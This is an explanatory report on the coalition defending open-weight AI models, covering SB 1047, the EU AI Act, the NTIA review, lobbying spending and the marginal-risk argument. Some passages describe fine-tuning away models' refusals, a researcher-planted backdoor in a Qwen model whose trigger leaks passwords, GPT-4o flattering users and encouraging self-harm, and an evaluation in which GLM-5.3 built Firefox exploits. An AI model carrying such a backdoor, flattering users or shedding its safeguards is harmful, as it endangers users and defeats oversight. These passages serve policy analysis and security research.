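# The coalition defending open-weight AI models and its record on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the NTIA review

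## What are open weights, and what would it mean to restrict them?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta's Llama models are an American example, and DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen family are Chinese ones. Since 2023 Meta, venture investors, startups, academics and open-source groups have opposed rules that would limit the publication of weights. They have no common organisation, so "the open-weight coalition" is a convenient name for people who often take the same side. In 2023 and 2024 they fought over a Californian bill (SB 1047), the European Union's AI Act and a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. The debate resumed in 2026, as Chinese open-weight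 models drew close to the best American ones.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta published in 2024, has about eight billion of them, hence the name. In training, a program runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Finding good values is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The finished weights are ordinary computer files. Anyone who has them, along with the plan of the calculations and a program to carry them out, has a working model.

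That person can run the model on a laptop, if it is small, or on rented servers, and the developer doesn't see how they use it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) mentions health care and finance as fields where this privacy matters. The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can teach a model a minority language or the conventions of medical notes for far less than the original training cost, and the holder can publish the result, called a derivative model. By mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Qwen models formed the base of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety group Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese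 developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because those models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers send requests and receive answers through a chat page or a programming interface (API), but never hold the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. With a closed model, the company controls your dealings with the helper, whereas an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

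The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places models on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. Next come models available only through a single application (the image generator Midjourney v7), models that other software can call (Anthropic's Claude 4), and models that customers may fine-tune through the developer's interface without receiving the weights (OpenAI's GPT-5). Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, come after these. The most open releases also include the training data and code, some with limits on use and some with none.

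"Open-source AI" properly belongs near that far end, although newspapers and lobbyists use the phrase for almost anything downloadable. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, as ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* summarises it. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, weights count as open source only if they are released with the code and "data information" behind them. The developer does not have to release all the training data. Yann Dietrich, quoted in InfoQ (2024), explained that a description is enough if a skilled person could use it to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama falls short because Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its licence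 and does not release the training code. The distinction matters in Europe because the AI Act's exemptions depend on the licence as well as on whether the weights can be downloaded.

### Why publication is different

Nobody can recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each person with a copy would decide whether to switch to it.

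Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to take the file down. Very large models are a partial exception because most people who use them rent space in commercial data centres, which are easier to reach with a legal order than private laptops.

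Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that screen what goes in and what comes out. A holder can leave the filters off. The refusals are trained into the weights, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best hope to make the work laborious. It does not seem laborious at present. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions that no longer refuse. Safeguards can also weaken by accident, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect.

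Closed models have similar weaknesses. Users trick them with clever prompts, and NTIA noted that customers can weaken safeguards by fine-tuning through an API. But the company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix the model for everyone at once. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data may still work as a defence after the weights are published, because the model has less to reveal once its refusals are gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as ten times as effective as defences added after training. The evidence is mixed, though, and Casper and colleagues report one test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work.

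Both sides of the dispute mostly accept these facts but disagree about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

Regulators therefore have to impose controls early. NTIA wrote of a "policymaking runway", the time between when leading closed models gain an ability and when open-weight models gain it. A restriction works best during that period, which is now short. According to National Law Review, the US government's AI evaluators judged in July 2026 that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 was comparable overall to an American model about six months older.

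### Kinds of restriction

Possible restrictions range from paperwork to bans. The table lists them from mildest to strictest, but the order is approximate because a harsh version of one measure can do more to stop publication than a mild version of the next.

| Restriction | Who has to act | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: developers report facts about a model to a regulator or the public | Developers | Unaffected |
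| Testing before release: developers check a model for dangerous abilities | Developers, perhaps with outside auditors or a government laboratory | Unaffected |
| Liability for later misuse: developers pay for harm that others do with a model | People or public authorities who sue, and the courts | Stay in use, though the developer may have to answer for them |
| Procurement limits: public bodies stop buying or using certain models | Government buyers and their contractors | Reached on those bodies' own systems only |
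| Export controls: developers need permission to pass a model to foreigners | The export authority and developers | Unaffected |
| Licensing: developers need official permission to publish | A regulator and developers | Unaffected |
| Ban on publication: developers may not release the weights | Developers and hosting sites | Unaffected, unless the law also forbids possession or use |

Under a disclosure requirement, the developer still decides whether to publish the weights. For example, President Biden's October 2023 executive order instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

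Testing is harder to classify because it depends largely on what happens to a model that fails. NTIA recommended that the government decide which models should be tested before their weights become public, and that the results be public where possible, but it attached no automatic consequence to a bad result. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release with concrete safety criteria for each, and no release at all for a model that its developer cannot release safely. An August 2026 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press called for a ban on models that fail a mandatory review, which would make testing hard to distinguish from licensing. A serious test of an open-weight model also has to cover what the model can do after someone has tampered with it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

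A liability law can discourage developers from releasing weights even if it never mentions open release. Developers can't monitor or withdraw copies of a model once its weights are public, so they might reasonably keep the weights private if they may have to pay for what a stranger does with a modified copy. Much would depend on how the law is drafted, particularly how much care it expects and whether it still counts a derivative as the original developer's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the question of who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm as unsettled. Casper and colleagues add that many people in several jurisdictions may have handled a derivative, which makes blame harder to trace.

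Procurement limits are the only measure in the table that directly removes installed copies, since an agency can order its own staff to delete a program. Private users could keep using their copies. But NTIA also listed procurement rules among the ways the government might support open models.

The effect of an export control depends heavily on who holds the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. It could not have withdrawn them if the weights had been public. According to Just Security, a control on future open releases would require developers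 to check their users' identities, which would destroy "the core of open access". In practice, then, an export control on weights comes close to a ban on publishing them. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, which the next administration rescinded, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not those of open-weight models. China could also restrict exports of weights. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) describes a Chinese proposal that has worried foreign startups that depend on Chinese models.

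"Licence" can mean the terms a developer sets for users or, when licensing is a restriction, the state's permission to publish weights at all. Requiring that permission raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Some commenters to NTIA argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing regime.

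NTIA described a milder form of publication ban, in which the public may use a hosted version of the model while the weights stay private. The standard objection to any ban is about enforcement, and an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press quotes a version of it from the reporter Tony Peng. He argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would bind law-abiding companies while bad actors downloaded the files abroad. In reply, the piece compares this argument to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. Peng's objection is strong against a ban on a model that has already been released, but weaker against a rule that stops a domestic developer from releasing a new one, unless a foreign developer is about to release one as good.

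Restricting existing copies would require a further law against possessing or using them. In July 2026, while Washington was discussing limits on Chinese models, the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asked how such a law would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or a derivative improved by an American startup and later hosted in Europe.

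### Compute thresholds

Most of these measures have to define which models they cover, and lawmakers have usually done this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) The reporting rule that followed Biden's order used 10^26 operations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had published by the end of 2024, took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, a little over a third of the threshold.

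A developer can work out such a number before training begins, but it is a crude guide to danger. NTIA accepted it as a first filter but warned that better methods would make any fixed figure obsolete. It pointed to a similar problem with the executive order's other measure, the number of weights. Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use model, yet on several benchmarks it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which was large enough. Some biological design tools are smaller still. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, a rule also has to say whether a derivative inherits the compute total of the model it came from.

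### The three contests

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, open or closed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, those able to do many kinds of task. It exempts providers of open-source models from some of those duties unless the models fall into the Act's top category, "systemic risk". In July 2024, after a review that drew 332 public comments, NTIA advised the government not to restrict the availability of weights "at this time" and to monitor the risks.

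None of SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the NTIA review involved a general ban on open weights, so it is wrong to say that the coalition defeated one in 2024. The NTIA review came closest because it considered prohibition as one option, but only for "specific classes" of dual-use foundation models. Biden's order reserved that term for large models with abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public health. NTIA could also only give advice.

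## Who belongs to the coalition, and what does each member gain?

The coalition has no membership list, so the best guide to who belongs is who signed its letters and paid for its lobbying. By that measure it includes Meta, IBM and Nvidia, the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, many startups, a few nonprofits and several well-known computer scientists. Most of the companies sell something people need alongside a model, or use models to sell something else, so they benefit when models are free. The nonprofits and academics mostly want to study and build on models they couldn't afford to train.

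### From open letters to "Little Tech"

The first joint effort came in July 2023, when Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, Creative Commons and EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online chat server, asked EU lawmakers to adapt the AI Act to the way open-source developers work. That same month, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, which gave startups a capable free model and a reason to defend it.

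Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness at the end of October, the same week that Biden signed his executive order on AI and the British government prepared to host a summit on AI safety. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded Google's main AI laboratory. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and argued that public scrutiny makes the technology safer. LeCun also signed a narrower letter to Biden that a16z organised days later. Its signatories feared that the order's definition of a dual-use model would burden small companies with paperwork that only large ones could afford.

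In December 2023, IBM and Meta formally organised part of the coalition by launching the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, CERN, NASA and several universities. The list overstates the political support, because joining a research consortium did not commit NASA to a view on Californian legislation. The Alliance itself criticised SB 1047 in May 2024 and later argued for a veto, saying the bill would burden open-source developers and leave startups more reliant on proprietary systems.

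In July 2024 a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, published "The Little Tech Agenda", which argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech". The agenda covered cryptocurrency and taxation as well as AI, so the freedom to publish weights was one item in a much wider programme. Most of the election money described below went to that wider programme.

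### Why a free model can be good business

Anyone running a model needs chips, somewhere to run them and people who can make the system work, as well as the weights. Economists call goods that people use together complements. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises.

Suppose a clinic pays a closed developer $100,000 a year to summarise its records, and the developer spends $40,000 of this on computing. (The figures are invented.) If the clinic switched to a free open-weight model, it might spend $50,000 on rented computing and $20,000 on an engineer. The clinic would save $30,000 and computing suppliers would take in $10,000 more, while the closed developer would lose its sale. Clinics that could not afford $100,000 might start using AI this way too.

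Nvidia earns money from both open and closed models, because closed developers also buy its chips. But it has reason to prefer many small buyers. Google runs its closed Gemini models largely on chips it designed itself, and other large cloud companies are also developing their own. A clinic or startup that downloads a model won't design its own chips. When Nvidia released a model in August 2026 that runs on a single chip, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "Free AI should be great for chips", according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion piece by the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee.

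Hugging Face hosts models that most people can download for free, and charges some customers for extra features and computing. It gains when developers publish more models, because more people visit and a few of them become paying customers. IBM sells software and consulting to companies that want to run AI on their own machines, and it can charge for that work whether or not the model is free.

Meta benefits less directly because its income comes from advertising. It uses models in its own products and doesn't need to charge for them, so giving them away loses it few sales and makes it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. Mark Zuckerberg gave other reasons in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He also expected outsiders to improve Llama and build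 tools around it. He noted that Meta had saved billions of dollars by sharing its data-centre designs, which encouraged suppliers to standardise on them.

Meta still has to pay for the training, and rivals can use what it publishes, so the argument depends on Meta continuing to earn its money elsewhere. If it sold access to its best models, free weights would compete with that product. Meta has already wavered. It launched its flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026 and released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

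The same reasoning explains why OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, have mostly stayed outside the coalition. A commercial interest does not show that anyone's stated reasons are insincere, since a company can believe openness is good for the world and also profit from it.

### What each group brings

Meta contributed Llama, which thousands of businesses and researchers were already using in 2024, so lawmakers could see what a restriction would put at risk. Meta also has one of the largest lobbying operations in Washington. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted 86 lobbyists working for it in the second quarter of 2026.

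The investors bring money, political connections and the ability to mobilise founders quickly. They say rules written for giants will crush small companies. Andreessen wrote in November 2025 that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer". Cheaper models also make the companies they invest in more profitable. But a16z owns shares in more than 142 AI companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to a profile of Andreessen by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence on government. Y Combinator, which gives young startups money and training in return for shares, also has a stake in OpenAI. These investors profit from both closed and open models, so it makes sense for them to oppose almost any AI regulation.

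Their access to the White House may matter more than their lobbying budgets. Andreessen belongs to President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, and Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026. The Revolving Door Project repeats a former official's claim to Bloomberg that a16z's chief lobbyist can veto any AI proposal in the administration, but the claim deserves caution because it comes from one unnamed person.

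Startups want open weights to save money, protect their privacy, fine-tune freely, and avoid relying on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, a coding startup in which a16z had invested, after Musk's SpaceX bought the company behind it. Huang claimed in January that 80% of startups build on open models, but he has a commercial interest as a chip seller, and the figure needs independent support. Bhattacharjee reports that large companies have reduced their use of open models because they will pay more for support and the best performance. Startups are most useful to the coalition as constituents, because a small founder who fears a new law is a more sympathetic witness than a trillion-dollar company.

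The open-source nonprofits make the most principled case for open weights. EleutherAI was publishing models, with their training data and code, before Meta released any version of Llama. Its researchers want others to be able to reproduce and check their work, and a rule against publication would end much of what the group does. Mozilla has campaigned for an open web since long before the AI boom, although it gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Neither organisation has much money to spend on politics, but they bring the coalition technical knowledge and a reputation for independence, which its companies can't supply themselves.

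Academics lend the coalition authority, but some also have commercial interests. LeCun was a professor at New York University and held a senior job at Meta when he signed the 2023 letters. Ng runs an investment fund and sells online courses. In 2024 Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), co-founded World Labs, a startup in which a16z invested. Ng says lawmakers should regulate harmful applications and leave the underlying technology alone. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), his account of the SB 1047 campaign, Ng credited investors with organising people, Li and HAI with reaching politicians, and LeCun and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, with making the public argument for openness.

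The researchers who did most to shape the policy debate had less at stake financially. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang at Stanford worked with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton on the idea of marginal risk. They asked for evidence that open models add to existing dangers and found that most published studies had not supplied it, but they did not argue that weights should never be regulated. They do have a professional interest of a kind, because their field needs access to weights. Bhattacharjee cites an August 2026 study in which 44% of research papers that used a single family of models used an open one.

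IBM wants to sell services around open models, as it has long done with open-source software. In 2019 it bought Red Hat, the leading company in that business, for $34 billion. It publishes its own Granite models under a permissive licence. It brought the coalition corporate customers, lobbyists and a willingness to organise others. Unlike Meta, it does not own a social network that draws attacks from politicians.

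### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Nvidia became a leading member later than the others. It was not among the companies named at the AI Alliance's launch, although its rivals AMD and Intel were. In March 2026 it assembled the Nemotron Coalition, a group of eight laboratories including France's Mistral, to build advanced open models. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped write the industry's open letter against restrictions on open weights.

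On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of only about $150 million a year. Nvidia is paying mainly for Hugging Face's position in the industry. The site has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*.

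Delangue had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the previous year. Lilly's *It's Official* (2026) recalled his view that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI". This time he approached Huang, saying that Hugging Face needed more resources and scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. Huang has promised that Hugging Face will carry everyone's models and won't require Nvidia's hardware. Commenters cited in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make the site's models run fastest on its own chips.

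Nvidia and Hugging Face expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), and European regulators in particular may examine it closely. If they allow it, AMD and Intel will have to reach many open-source developers through a site owned by Nvidia, their strongest competitor. Hugging Face will gain a very rich backer but will no longer be able to present itself as an independent voice.

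### The money, and what it pays for

Nobody outside these organisations can say how much they have spent on defending open weights. Companies that lobby Congress disclose a total and a list of topics, but not their position on each topic or whether they got their way (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). Meta's filing for early 2026 covered privacy, encryption and data flows as well as AI (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). The Financial Times found in July 2026 that AI companies were lobbying on several subjects, including rules on publishing model parameters, data centres and the release of new models (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026).

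Lobbying totals have grown. When a16z first registered to lobby, in the third quarter of 2023, it reported $120,000, against $5.1 million for Meta and $1.6 million for IBM, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). By 2025, a16z was spending slightly more than the venture capital industry's trade association, The American Bazaar reported. Meta's 2025 total was the largest of any company in any industry, according to the Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending slightly more than Anthropic and much more than OpenAI. That comparison is approximate because Nvidia uses a different accounting method, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

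Larger sums have gone to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections without coordinating with candidates. The main one on the coalition's side, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Meta created its own super PACs for state elections, which The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributed to the company's worry about differing state rules on AI. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, reported that Meta then took back more than a third of the money in July and August. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* has the latest spending totals for the November elections.

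| Spender | Period | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, federal lobbying | 2025 | $26.29 million | Many subjects, including AI | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| Meta, federal lobbying | April to June 2026 | Nearly $6 million | Many subjects, including AI | Issue One |
| Nvidia, federal lobbying | July to September 2026 | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, quantum computing and other subjects | Infobae |
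| a16z, federal lobbying | January to March 2026 | $660,000 | AI, cryptocurrency and other subjects | Revolving Door Project |
| a16z, payments to a Californian lobbying firm | 2023 and 2024 | $129,750 | Opposition to SB 1047 | Revolving Door Project |
| Meta, four super PACs | 2026 elections | $65 million, less $25 million in refunds | State candidates friendly to the AI industry | Anastasakos |
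| Leading the Future | 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Candidates who favour light federal rules | NDTV Profit |

Only the payment against SB 1047 went to a fight in which open weights were a central issue, so the rest of the table does not count as spending on open weights. SB 1047 also covered closed models. The figure for that payment leaves out the cost of a16z's own staff and campaign website, so the true sum was higher.

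Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million by March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. OpenAI makes its money from closed models, so Brockman would have little reason to finance a campaign for open weights but good reason to want lighter regulation. The Revolving Door Project lists $50 million from a16z as well as $25 million from Andreessen, but the $50 million appears to be the two founders' personal gifts, so adding the figures would count Andreessen's gift twice. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced more than $140 million in April, whereas Citation Needed found $80.8 million in the network's disclosed receipts.

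The coalition's money did not make its cause popular. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future planned advertisements about immigration and the economy that might never mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported, but many held safe seats. Some of its beneficiaries favour regulation, including Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida and who came out in favour of state AI rules. In New York, the super PAC spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. NDTV Profit reports that this victory mobilised its opponents and angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Public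 First, a rival group that Anthropic helped to fund, spent more than $63 million.

### Is it a front for Big Tech?

Critics argue that talk of startups and hobbyists disguises a campaign on behalf of large companies. The best evidence comes from the SB 1047 dispute. The bill's main duties fell on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few startups could build. Yet a16z and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy" while holding shares in OpenAI, as Transformer noted in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board.

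Large firms could also oppose the bill less visibly, through trade associations. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade associations that did, including TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress. As Transformer acknowledges, membership doesn't prove that a company agreed with its association. But it lets a company pay dues to an organisation that opposes a bill without having to defend that opposition in public. Associations spend modestly in Washington, where TechNet reported $440,000 for the second quarter of 2026, but TechNet's staff can speak for dozens of companies.

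The usual reply is that many members compete with Big Tech. Mistral and other small developers want customers who might otherwise use OpenAI or Google, and AMD and Intel want Nvidia's customers. The large companies also disagree about open weights. Microsoft and Meta signed the July 2026 letter, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

The reply is convincing on open weights. EleutherAI's researchers would want to publish models whatever Meta did, and a startup that runs its product on a downloaded model has its own reasons to oppose a ban. The reply is much less convincing on AI regulation in general, because a16z has lobbied against Californian bills on copyright, automated decisions and children's use of chatbots, none of which was mainly about publishing weights. OpenAI's president and a16z's founders could finance the same super PAC because they agreed about regulation, even though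 their companies differ over openness.

The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar pattern in 1983, using laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays as an example. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the stores were closed. The Baptists were sincere and weren't a front for the bootleggers, but the moral case they made to politicians helped the bootleggers make money. Since 2023, open-source researchers have played a role much like the Baptists' role. They gave the companies an argument about science and competition that the companies could not have made as credibly alone, but had little control over how a16z or Meta used it.

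## How strong is the case for leaving open weights alone?

The coalition's arguments hold up well for most models people use today but are much weaker for the few most capable models, especially those that can attack software. The fullest recent statement is the open letter of July 24, 2026, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not join. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, let outsiders check models and help defenders against cyberattacks, and that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Academics supplied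 the other main argument, that the marginal risk is low.

### Competition and cost

Companies save a lot of money with open-weight models. The European online bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the next year. Downloading a model also spares a company the cost of training one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) estimates that the computing to train the Llama 2 family cost about $6 million at the prices of the time. Leading models now cost far more.

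Kapoor and colleagues also saw limits to how much open weights help competition. Open weights increase competition among companies that build on models, but probably do little about concentration among suppliers of chips and computing power. Developers of open models also lack the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products.

A critic who accepts all of this can still favour restricting only the most dangerous models, because that would leave most of the savings intact. But skill at programming overlaps with skill at cyberattacks, so such a rule would probably also keep back some of the best cheap coding models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it advertised the model as a leader in programming and as able to find security flaws, and credited the same further training for all the gains, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models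 in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

### What outsiders can check

The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. Mazin Gilbert, who runs a Linux Foundation project on AI agents, made the same point in Lisbon. Cybernews reported him as saying that people can fix an open model's vulnerabilities because everyone can see them. The argument from research is stronger. Scientists need weights to study how models work inside. They also need models to stay available, and Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers regularly retire theirs, which stops anyone from repeating earlier experiments.

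Nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented chip. When they ran the model in a coding tool, a secret trigger made it hand over the project's passwords. They warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Some faults come from the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private.

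Developers also cannot fix the copies people already have. In response to the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. The opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him, CBS News reported. His company sells closed models, so he is an interested party, as are most of the signatories.

A developer could give weights to selected researchers without publishing them. This would preserve much of the scientific benefit, but the developer would decide who could examine its model.

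### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues turned marginal risk into a six-step test, and NTIA relied on the same idea in its 2024 advice. The 25 authors were mainly academics, but they included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla's AI company and EleutherAI. Their own worked example was an attacker who uses a model to find flaws in software:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here the attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state.
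2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until it breaks. They also have a built-in advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to protect everything.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies put several layers of protection around their systems, run the same tools on their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws.
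4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. In early 2024 the authors knew of no attacker who had successfully used one for this purpose. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably spot such misuse, since honest engineers also ask models to look for flaws.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt. Models can improve fuzzers, and Google was already using them to explain what suspicious files do.
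6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence.

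Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They claimed only that those studies had failed to demonstrate added risk, though advocates of open weights sometimes treat the finding as proof of safety. Whether that is enough depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting something makes sense in most areas of policy, but it makes less sense when nobody can reverse the release. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework cannot account for unforeseen risks or weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

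The cyber example is much less convincing now, mostly at steps 4 and 6. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit security flaws after a software maker had published the fix but before users had received it. Its researchers told the model which version of the Firefox browser to attack and gave it the public code changes made since. The model identified the changes that fixed security flaws, then built attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to a Russian-language article, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

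The result is impressive but limited. All six attacks used the same unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The model had to find the flaw each time, but Mozilla fixed it on October 27, after Epoch reported it. The researchers could not reproduce the attack on Chrome after spending about $100,000. They also built the test environment themselves, so the study doesn't show that an unskilled criminal could do the same, or that any criminal has.

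### Compared with what?

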